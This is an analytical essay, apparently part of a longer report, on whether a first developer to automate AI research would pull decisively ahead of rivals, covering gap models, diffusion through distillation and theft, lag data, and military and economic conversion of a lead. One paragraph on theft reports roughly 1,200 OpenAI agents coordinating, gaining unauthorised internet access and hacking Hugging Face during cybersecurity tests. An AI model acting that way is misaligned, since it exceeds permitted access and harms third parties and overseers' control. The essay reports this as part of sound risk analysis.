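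A software explosion could happen entirely on chips the leader already controls, so the leader would need little cooperation from others. Forethought thinks it would most likely begin in the United States and could concentrate power in a single company. An explosion that also required new chips would depend on firms such as TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them. Suppliers in South Korea and Japan would also have influence. An explosion that required new factories would favour countries that can build quickly, and Forethought names China and the Gulf states as likely participants.

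These explosions could also follow one another. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves quickly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows, and the slower chip-based loops take over later. The leader would then have much better AI than anyone else, but would have to wait for chips from suppliers that its rivals could also buy from. It might use its better systems to design chips, and its higher income to buy a larger share of production. Its suppliers, and the governments that regulate them, would still have months or years to decide how many chips it could buy.

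## Would the first developer to automate pull away from its rivals?

Premise 4 is that the leader's capability gap widens faster than followers can close it. The capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are than a follower's at a given time. It is easy to confuse with the time lead, which is how many months the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Acceleration widens the capability gap but does not by itself change the time lead.

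### Two developers on the same curve

Chan and colleagues calculate a curve for a single developer in which software quality doubles nine times in about 17 months after full automation. The figures below assume that a second developer automates three months after the first and then makes exactly the same progress, with each developer's software quality set to 1 when it automates. Chan and colleagues did not apply their curve to rivals, so these figures are only arithmetic based on their equation, not forecasts about real companies.

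| Months since the leader automated | Leader's software quality | Follower's software quality | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.6 times |
| 7.9 | 4 | 2.2 | 1.9 times |
| 12.5 | 16 | 6 | 2.7 times |
| 15.1 | 64 | 14 | 4.6 times |
| 17.2 | 512 | 35 | 15 times |

The leader is three months ahead in every row. That lead amounts to about two-thirds of a doubling when the follower starts and 3.9 doublings when the leader finishes its ninth, because by then the leader is improving almost three times as fast as the follower.

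The gap cannot keep growing forever, because software must eventually reach a limit. If the leader reaches a hard limit after nine doublings, the follower reaches it three months later, closing a gap that took well over a year to build. Most of the catching up happens near the end of those three months. Two and a half months after the leader stops improving, its software is still twice as good as the follower's.

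If progress slows after automation, a fixed time lead gives the leader a shrinking advantage. In Eth and Davidson's example with an r of 0.7, a follower three months behind would begin with software about a fifth as good as the leader's. By the time the leader finished its fifth doubling, the follower's software would be more than half as good.

A sudden jump at the moment of automation has the opposite effect. With an eightfold jump, Forethought's median estimate, the leader would finish all nine doublings in a little over two months, before the follower had automated. For a few weeks, the leader's software would be more than 500 times as good as the follower's, though its time lead would still be three months. The leader's software advantage therefore depends on how long its time lead is compared with the period of rapid progress.

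### What would lengthen the time lead

The time lead grows only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to get from one level to the next. The table below varies the follower's speed and keeps everything else the same, including the follower's three-month delay at the start.

| Follower | Capability gap when the leader finishes nine doublings | How much later the follower finishes nine |
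|---|---|---|
| Progresses 20% faster than the leader did at every level | 1.3 times | A few days |
| Progresses exactly as the leader did | 15 times | 3 months |
| Progresses 20% slower than the leader did at every level | 49 times | 7 months |
| Never automates, and doubles its software quality every 4.5 months | 58 times | 26 months |

On the day the leader finishes, the last two followers look almost equally far behind, but one needs seven months to reach the same point and the other needs more than two years. The first is already accelerating, while the second has no automation and therefore no way to speed up. An outsider who measured only the capability gap on that day could not tell which follower was which.

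A 20% difference is small compared with the differences in computing power between leading developers. If extra chips made a follower 20% faster, it would overtake the leader in about month 18. The leader's time lead will grow only if it keeps some advantage in speed, such as more compute or better data, and automating first does not guarantee one.

Now suppose the follower immediately receives half of every advance the leader makes and uses its own research only to find the other half. The follower would draw level after about six months. If the sharing began late, it might not be enough, because once the leader's software is about six times as good as the follower's, the leader progresses more than twice as fast. The follower would then gain less than the leader, even with half of the leader's new advances added to everything it discovers alone. On the three-month path, the leader passes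 this point just before month 16. The follower would also benefit less if its researchers kept rediscovering what it had already received.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

The difference between the two quantities undermined a well-known argument that gradual progress could still leave one project decisively ahead. In 2019 Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, that AI progress would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought that a great power with a 30-year lead in the industrial era could have conquered everyone else, since ships and aircraft became obsolete within decades. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of four months to three years would give the same advantage. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and he expected that a project could keep one by hoarding its ideas. He put the chance that one project would be able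 to gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

Kokotajlo withdrew part of this argument in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage). He had treated a lead in secret ideas as if it were a lead in time. If every project hoards its ideas, the one with the most ideas makes the fastest progress, so its lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same. He compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but the second car is still three seconds behind.

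When projects share ideas, the time lead shrinks. Suppose the leading project makes only 10% of the discoveries it uses and takes the rest from public research. In Kokotajlo's comparison, most of the first car's acceleration then comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the time between them falls sharply. If a rival would need three years to rediscover the leader's secrets at today's pace, it would need less than four months once public research had made everyone ten times as fast.

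"My original argument was wrong," he wrote. He still thinks that faster progress shortens the lead needed for dominance, and that leads of that length are common. He also guesses that a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

His correction weakens the claim about sole possession less than it weakens his original argument. It applies "to the extent that takeoff is distributed", in his words, because shared progress shortens the lead. If only one developer had fully automated its research, it would produce much of the acceleration itself, and its rivals would benefit only when they automated too or obtained its results.

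A commenter asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that he would like to see historical data. If dominance depends on the capability gap, even a constant time lead becomes more dangerous as progress accelerates.

### RAND's model of widening gaps

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models two competing economies to find out when an early lead in advanced AI fades and when it keeps growing. A decisive economic advantage exists when feedback keeps widening the leader's economic lead, so the follower cannot catch up in any useful time. The term refers to income and does not imply that the leader can coerce anyone.

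Sytsma tracks how far the leader is ahead in technology (x), in deployment of AI across the economy (z) and in hardware (h). The symbol Δ marks a gap between the leader and the follower, on a logarithmic scale. A gap of 0 means that they are equal, and a gap of 1 means that the leader's level is about 2.7 times the follower's. The three equations give the yearly change in each gap:

change in Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

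change in Δz = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × (the amount by which Δz exceeds Δh, if any)

change in Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

Δy is the income gap, and φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's initial advantages, which last for a set period and then fade.

In the technology equation, β (beta) measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely. The equation uses the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps, because an economy learns only from AI that it has the hardware to run. In the deployment equation, ρ (rho) measures how much better technology encourages wider use, and τ (tau) measures how much a shortage of hardware limits that use. In the hardware equation, μ (mu) measures how much a richer leader spends on building more capacity.

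Each λ (lambda) measures how a gap affects its own growth and is unrelated to the λ in the growth model, which measured returns to research labour. If λx is −0.14, copying and catch-up halve the technology gap about every five years, unless something else widens it. If λx is 0.5, the gap doubles on its own about every 17 months. A leader that started with technology 10% better than its rivals' would then have technology about three times as good as theirs after five years, even if it learned nothing from wider use.

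A positive λx represents the feedback loop of automated research, in which better AI makes the leader improve faster than the follower. If both developers have automated, the growth model produces this effect only when r is above 1. If r is below 1, the better system improves at a lower percentage rate than the worse one, and the gap closes. Someone who doubts premise 2 therefore also has reason to doubt that λx is positive.

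The gaps can also widen when λx is negative. In what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, the leader learns from wider use how to build better AI, which is then used even more widely. This outweighs catch-up if β × ρ is greater than λx × λz. In the hardware loop, the leader spends its extra income on more data centres, which let it use more AI, learn more and earn more. A shortage of hardware can then protect the leader, because the follower cannot afford to build as quickly.

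To estimate how large λx could be, Sytsma supposes that only the leader has automated AI R&D:

λx ≈ θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4

The 1.4 is the yearly growth of software efficiency, on a logarithmic scale, if it doubles every six months. Here m is how many times faster automation makes software progress, s is the share of software progress that improves technology in the broad sense used here, and θ (theta) is the share of the extra speed that remains as a gap after rivals have copied what they can. Sytsma sets m at 4, s at 0.5 and θ at 0.25, which gives 0.53. He rounds this down to 0.5 and uses it as the highest value of λx.

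### What happened in the simulations

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of up to 20 years, drawing most of the parameter values at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In half the runs capital adjusted quickly, meaning investment soon followed higher productivity, and in the other half it adjusted slowly.

| Head start | Runs that converge, fast capital | Runs that reach a 100-fold income gap, fast capital | Runs that reach a 100-fold income gap, slow capital |
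|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 58% |

In the remaining runs, the gaps were growing, but the leader's income had not reached 100 times the follower's by the end. Starting from equal incomes, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to reach that ratio in 20 years.

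A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the two sides converged. This follows from the equations, in which the strength of the feedback determines whether the gaps eventually shrink, and the head start determines only how large they are when the feedback becomes the dominant effect.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive λx. The hardware loop accounted for 80 of the other 82, and the development flywheel accounted for two. In a plain-language summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median of about 10 years to reach that gap with a positive λx and about 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs with a positive λx took about three years.

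Sytsma also tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" combines controls on advanced chips with measures to slow the leader's research and its building of new capacity. "Ecosystem containment" limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries, for instance through technical standards and rules on government purchasing. The table shows how often the strongest version of each policy prevented a 100-fold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

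| Policy | λx above zero | λx below zero |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | 1% | 19% |

When strong denial failed to stop a self-reinforcing technology lead from growing into a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years. If the follower began strong denial much earlier, it prevented the gap in about a quarter of these cases.

### How much the results depend on the inputs

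The 46% and the 62% depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they are not estimates of the probability that a leader will dominate. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed from the start that the technology gap would reinforce itself. The gaps always diverge in those runs, because he allowed none of the other feedback that could cancel a positive λx.

The published counts allow a rough correction. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (78%) reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λx, 82 (5%) did. Whether a run reaches that gap therefore depends mostly on the sign of λx, which the overall share doesn't show. Someone who accepts all the other ranges but thinks λx has only a 20% chance of being positive should put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 20%.

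Nobody has measured θ, the share of the extra speed that rivals fail to copy. The formula would give a λx of about 0.2 if θ were 0.1, and about 1 if it were 0.5. Replacing Sytsma's fourfold speed-up with Forethought's eightfold one would also raise λx, to about 1.2.

A deeper problem is that the formula treats a steady speed advantage as if it compounded. A leader that always improves four times as fast as its rival adds the same amount to the logarithmic gap each year, about 0.5 after Sytsma's two reductions. But λx makes the yearly increase proportional to the existing gap, so the two calculations agree only when the gap is exactly 1. Adding 0.5 a year would make the leader's technology about 150 times as good as an initially equal rival's after ten years. Compounding at 0.5 from a gap of 1 would, over the same period, produce a ratio more than 60 digits long. The leader's speed advantage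 might grow with the gap, but how quickly would depend on r, which the formula omits.

Sytsma acknowledges that catch-up in the model does not become proportionally stronger as the gap widens. If it did, fewer runs would diverge, and in some the gap would level off at a very large size instead of growing without limit. Some strengthening seems likely, because a follower that is far behind has more to copy and can avoid more of the leader's mistakes.

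Holding λx constant for 20 years is also hard to reconcile with an intelligence explosion. In the example of two developers on the same curve, the logarithmic capability gap grows about sixfold in 14 months, which implies an average λx of about 1.5, three times the highest value in the simulations. Yet the follower is never more than three months behind, and it catches up soon after the leader reaches a ceiling. Rapid growth in the gap over one year may therefore be a poor predictor of the gap over the next two decades.

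The policy results partly reflect how weak Sytsma made the policies. Even the strong version of full-stack denial lowered λx by only 0.06, so a value of 0.3 became 0.24 and the gap remained self-reinforcing. The 12% figure is evidence that a modest slowdown would usually come too late. A follower that could cut off most of the leader's chip supply might do much better.

### Followers that learn from the leader

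Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models several developers that each improve their own AI and also learn from one another. Its central quantity is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. It compares how much an improvement in AI speeds up later research with how much harder further improvements have become. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

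In a scenario with closed laboratories, the leader's number starts at exactly 1, its rivals' numbers are lower, and little passes between them, so the gap widens gradually. In an open scenario, every developer's own number is below 1, but they learn so much from each other that improvements grow across the whole group. Going from human-level AI to far more capable AI then takes 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years in the closed scenario, even though Burtsev assumes the open developers put in 20% less research effort. All these numbers are illustrative.

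This complicates the advice to hoard research. Suppose two laboratories each have a number of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.5 from each other's. Together they reach 1.2, so their improvements build on one another. If the leader stops all exchange, it protects its secrets, but each laboratory falls back to 0.7 and the leader's own progress no longer accelerates. A developer whose number was above 1 without any help would lose less by ending the exchange. In Burtsev's main model, even that developer's acceleration ends once further research becomes hard enough, unless a breakthrough opens new possibilities.

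*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) divides the follower's progress into its own research and what it learns from the leader. Learning closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month, so the follower learns more when the gap is wide. In the paper's main scenario, that share is about 10.6%. The follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader.

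If this leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice the leader's six-month lead, because it would have less to learn as it got closer and would increasingly rely on its own slower research. A time lead can therefore understate how long a leader is safe from a rival that mostly copies. The follower in the earlier example caught up in exactly three months because it needed no help. A follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader and didn't rely on copying.

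A copier that overtakes the leader would not necessarily stay ahead. Gan's follower would do research at only 13% of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability and on the same date. In one scenario, the follower passes the leader during a three-year pause but then has nobody to learn from. The leader still reaches the final milestone first after it restarts.

When the leader keeps moving at a steady speed, the gap settles at:

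(leader's speed − speed of the follower's own research) / share of the gap closed each month

Suppose the leader makes one unit of progress a month, and the follower makes 0.2 units by itself and also closes 10.6% of the gap each month. The gap settles at about 7.5 units, or 7.5 months of the leader's work. If the leader then automates and becomes three times as fast while the follower does not, the gap grows to about 26 units, but that is only 8.8 months of the leader's work at its new speed. The leader's time lead at a steady speed would never exceed about nine and a half months, however fast it became.

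By contrast, the follower that never automated and learned nothing from the leader ended up more than two years behind. Gan chose the 10.6% to match another group's guesses about how far behind a follower would be and how long it would take to catch up, so the figure of nine and a half months is no more reliable than those guesses. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that advantages in AI already erode much faster than people who talk of an arms race assume. But followers have so far learned from leaders who work at human speed. If automation made the leader three times as fast, a follower would have to absorb about three times as much from it each month to keep closing a tenth of the gap.

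## How quickly would rivals obtain the same techniques?

A follower can learn the leader's techniques from its papers, products, former staff or stolen files, or discover them independently. Historical precedent suggests that followers catch up. As Sytsma notes, Britain lost its monopoly on industrial machinery despite efforts to keep it, and the United States later lost its dominance in semiconductors. Premise 5 is that automated AI research would be an exception.

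### Papers and products

A published paper conveys an idea, but usually not the code, data or failed attempts behind it. Leading American laboratories now rarely publish their advances, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), while Chinese developers still describe many of theirs. In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a roadmap for AI that improves itself. According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), they sorted 491 existing papers into five levels of self-improvement and placed 5.9% at the top level, where AI redesigns the improvement process. Much research on self-improvement is therefore public, but sustaining gains from one model generation to the next remains an open problem.

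A company that publishes nothing still shows what is possible when it releases a product. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has succeeded, others try harder. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers built their own within months, some with several times less training compute.

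Rivals had clues before o1 came out. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point to an earlier research paper and OpenAI's hiring of the researcher Noam Brown, and note that every major laboratory was publishing related work by mid-2024.

Copying a technique takes time even when rivals understand it. Epoch AI points out that a follower who understood a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, spend far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not let them skip most of the research.

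### Staff who change employer

Researchers who change employers take with them knowledge that papers omit, such as which approaches failed and why. They cannot take chips, or lawfully take code. Epoch AI mentions moves from OpenAI to the smaller French developer Mistral AI, but researchers also move to the companies with the most compute. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Researchers changing jobs probably does more to narrow the gaps between the leading American companies than to help China catch up with them.

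### Open-weight releases

An open-weight release provides a finished model that anyone with enough chips can run, modify and use for research. It need not include the training data or methods, so the recipient may be unable to build the next version. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and planned to release its weights within eleven days. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5, then the top model on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

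A leader in sole possession of automated research would be very unlikely to release that system, so open releases mostly spread the work of followers, which the leader can also use. Companies also change their release policies. Mark Zuckerberg published a defence of open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, at least at first.

### Training on another model's outputs

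In distillation, a developer has a stronger model answer many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model. It tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

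Distillation transfers less ability to smaller models. R1, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 71.5% on a benchmark of difficult science questions, while distilled models with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 62.1% and 33.8%. Developers probably also need their own reinforcement learning to produce strong reasoning across many kinds of task.

Kimi K3 may be an example of these limits. It scored 32.2% on a hacking test, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, which its owner can restrict.

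### Theft

Stealing a model and its code would give a rival a working system at once, without training one. The rival would still lack the leader's chips, experienced staff and any improvements made after the theft. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring some automated research systems to run on isolated networks, partly to keep anyone from copying the weights.

AI may make theft easier. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. Instead, they coordinated, gained unauthorised internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information. Agents with those abilities could also be used to steal a rival's research methods, although that did not happen in this incident and defenders can use such agents too.

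### Independent discovery

Two laboratories with similar models and the same public literature may find the same thing at nearly the same time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a central conjecture of computer science. It held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together, requires exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it with a computer-checked proof released on October 26, 2026, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input on October 16, ten days before OpenAI's release.

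One case is weak evidence about AI research. People notice when two companies discover the same thing, while a technique that only one company has found may remain secret. Researchers may also need expensive experiments to confirm that a training method is better, whereas a computer can check a proof. And OpenAI and Anthropic are the two companies most likely to have comparable internal models, so their near-tie is little evidence about a developer that is six months behind.

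### How far behind followers are

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and adjusts for their difficulty. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Under a stricter test, which requires the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag is six months. An earlier Epoch AI study had found an average lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

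Lags are usually longer for Chinese models and vary with the measure. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calculated that Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but around five months behind on Epoch AI's. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which scaling01 considers a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability.

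Most of these figures measure how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. The time lead is how long the follower will take to match the leader's current ability, and nobody can observe it until the follower has caught up. scaling01 estimated that leading Chinese developers would need almost nine months from April 2026 to match Claude Mythos Preview, or eleven months if the overall Chinese trend continued. When the leader speeds up, the backward-looking figure can be small while the time lead is much longer.

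| Follower | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, January–May 2026 | General index, generous test (Epoch AI) | 4 |
| Open models, January–May 2026 | General index, strict test (Epoch AI) | 6 |
| Chinese models since 2023 | General index (Epoch AI) | 7 on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Suite of benchmarks (CAISI) | About 8 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | 1.2–1.6 |
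| Kimi K3 | General index, looking backward (scaling01) | 4.4–5.3 |
| Leading Chinese developers | Forecast time to match Mythos Preview (scaling01) | About 9 |

Lambert (2026) points out in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number also doesn't show which abilities a follower has copied. In May, Dario Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited Kimi K3, released ten weeks later, as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But K3's strength was in other areas, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the leading models at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag of open models in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October, so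 Amodei's estimate has held up fairly well.

It is unclear whether followers are catching up faster. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent AI into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and find that open models have matched the first closed model of each era in about half the time it took in the previous one. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview in the reasoning era, while Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months in the agent era. But in late November, Ahmed reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

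The lags are much shorter among the leading American companies. Second Thoughts judged in spring 2026 that Google could not keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on the Artificial Analysis index. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on October 28 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), and by November 17 Anthropic led again with Claude Fable 5.2. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was fourth in late October, three points behind the best American model, according to a South Korean news report (박, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, 2026).

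### What the rankings leave out

Rankings include only the models that testers can use, so they understate the lead of a company that holds back its best system. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to scaling01. The public got Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability, 105 days later, on June 9. If a follower matched Fable four months after its release, it would be about seven and a half months behind Anthropic's own staff. The lag would be shorter if the follower had also used its model internally before release.

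Cloutier and colleagues note that such delays are not new. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training, about twice the delay they calculate for Mythos. This comparison gives no sign that companies are holding models back for longer, although they would have a stronger reason to hold back an automated researcher.

### Hanson's argument about sharing

In the 2008 debate, Hanson argued that innovation is spread across many firms, so each makes only a small share of the improvements it needs and buys, licenses or copies the rest. He therefore expected builders who exchange useful parts to outcompete one who tries to make everything alone. Yudkowsky replied that AI systems with different designs would find it hard to exchange what they had learned.

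Much of Yudkowsky's objection no longer holds, because distillation lets a model learn from another's written answers even if their internal designs differ. Alibaba's Qwen models improved greatly at mathematics after training on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. Hanson's wider conclusion is less secure because, as Epoch AI stresses, the leader can also learn from its rivals, and a technique that helps everyone equally leaves a tenfold difference in compute unchanged.

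Automation could also change where innovation happens. Suppose one company makes 10% of the world's useful AI discoveries. If automation makes that company eight times as productive without speeding up anyone else, its share rises to 47%. If it keeps its discoveries secret, its rivals would miss nearly half of all new discoveries even if they shared everything among themselves, while it could still use theirs.

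### Whether automation would slow diffusion

An automated laboratory could run with far fewer people who understand its methods. If AI agents devise a training technique and other agents apply it, an engineer who leaves may know little more than that it works. Knowing this would still help a rival decide what to try, but it would save less work than a full explanation.

The leader could also keep its best models for its own research. Second Thoughts notes that only Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos for ordinary software development in spring 2026. Selected outside organisations could use it for cybersecurity. Rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query, and they learn little from one that is never released. Competition has so far pushed companies to release models faster. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agent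 era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. But a company pulling away from its rivals would feel less of that pressure, and it could sell weaker models to pay for its chips.

A lag of four months would also matter more, because a faster leader makes more progress in that time.

But followers would have their own AI researchers, which could speed up copying. scaling01 ranks Kimi K3 alongside Claude Fable 5 at writing efficient low-level code for AI chips, a skill that makes experiments faster and cheaper. A follower with enough compute could have thousands of agents test possible explanations for a rival's new result. It would still have to wait for its training run, but so would the leader. If each new generation takes both companies three months to train, a follower that copies quickly might stay about one generation behind.

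### How slow diffusion would have to be

Runaway is possible without perfect secrecy, because the leader's capability gap keeps growing if it speeds up more than its followers shorten their lag. In the worked example with an r of 1.39, the time the leader needs to double its software quality falls from 4.5 months to about two weeks over 17 months. A follower that starts four months behind is almost one doubling behind. To stay that close, it would have to cut its lag to about 13 days, a ninefold reduction. If the lag remained at four months, the leader's software would end up more than 20 times as good as the follower's.

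A ninefold reduction is slightly more than three halvings. Cloutier and colleagues found about one halving per era, and the early scaling and reasoning eras each lasted more than a year. At that rate followers would fall further behind, although this evidence comes from companies where people still did most of the research. If r were below 1, the gap would shrink even if followers' lag stayed the same.

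With an initial eightfold jump, the leader would finish all nine doublings in just over two months, less than the three months a rival might need to train a copy. Publication, departing staff and distillation would all be too slow, so a follower would need to steal the system, rent it or already be close to building its own. A theft late in that period would also give the follower most of the leader's progress, so the leader would have to protect its systems throughout, which would be easier for two months than for seventeen.

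## Would a lead in AI become power over others?

A developer far ahead of its rivals in AI still operates in a country with police and courts, and other countries still have armies. Premise 6 is that the lead converts into military, economic or political power, so that the leader can make others do things they would now refuse to do, or keep them from interfering with its plans.

Each way of converting an AI lead into power takes time, and the length of the lead limits how much time the leader has. Suppose a state that is four months ahead starts a three-year programme to build a new weapon. Four months later, its rival has equally good AI and starts the same programme. If both build at the same speed, the leader will be the only one with the weapon for four months. That is useful only if the leader can win in that time, or if it has used its early advantage to slow the rival down.

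### Military power

Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could let a state turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Cyber operations would probably be the fastest route to such a lead because almost every step is digital. AI systems can search software for flaws, write code that exploits them and test it on a copy of the target, without waiting for anything to be manufactured. A leader can run as many of these systems as its chips allow.

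A leader with even a brief hacking advantage could extend a lead of months by stealing rival AI programmes' research, corrupting their experiments or shutting down their data centres. But defenders would have AI too, and Chan and colleagues think that attacks and defences might keep pace with each other in largely digital fields. A follower six months behind would defend itself with systems as good as the leader's were six months earlier. It could also disconnect important machines, rebuild damaged ones or retaliate with ordinary weapons.

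Better planning could also help the leader quickly, because the leader could apply it to the forces it already has. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with national security experts, describes military "traps", which are moves that look attractive but turn out badly several steps later. If one side's AI can plan far enough ahead to detect these traps and the other's cannot, the first side can set traps that its opponent cannot avoid. This advantage could appear suddenly, once one side's AI can plan enough steps ahead.

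New weapons would take longer. Amadori and colleagues list possibilities raised by believers in the dominance doctrine, including coordinated drone swarms and missile defences strong enough to defeat a nuclear attack. Someone would have to test these weapons and manufacture them in large numbers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science much more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments.

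Pruet and colleagues use missile submarines to show how faster science could affect nuclear deterrence. These submarines deter an attack because enemies cannot find them. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030, the field would make a century of progress at the old pace by 2040. The last of the twelve planned US Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, but the science would be 50 years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service. Even so, this progress would take a decade, and a state that knew how to detect submarines would still need to install sensors across the oceans.

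Experts disagree about whether science will speed up this much. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science down if its good predictions keep researchers attached to wrong theories.

Armed forces also have to learn to use what scientists give them. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on "the assimilation process". He compared a military that cannot adopt AI to someone whose jaw is wired shut at a feast.

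### Economic power

In Sytsma's simulations, the extreme outcome is a leader with 100 times the follower's income. From an equal start, a leader whose economy grows about 26 percentage points a year faster would reach that gap in 20 years. At that rate, the leader would be only 8% richer than the follower after four months, twice as rich after three years and ten times as rich after ten. Runs with a self-reinforcing technology lead reached the 100-fold gap sooner, after about 10 years on average, so the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's grew by nearly 60% a year.

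A leader that did get this far could outspend the follower on almost anything. If it put 10% of its income into AI hardware, a share that Sytsma associates with wartime mobilisation, it would spend as much in one year as the follower's whole economy produced in ten years. If the follower spent 5% of its income on defence, the leader could match that spending with 0.05% of its own income. It could also outbid the follower for chips and pay other countries to take its side.

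Most of this spending would still depend on construction and on workplaces adopting AI. Sytsma cites estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years to complete a data centre. Smartphones, which spread quickly, took about four years to go from 10% to 50% adoption. AI might shorten these times, but the simulations also assume that it can replace human labour perfectly and that companies can deploy it reliably. A widening gap can also remain small for a long time. In the runs where the gap was growing but had not reached 100-fold after 20 years, the leader was on average about 30% richer.

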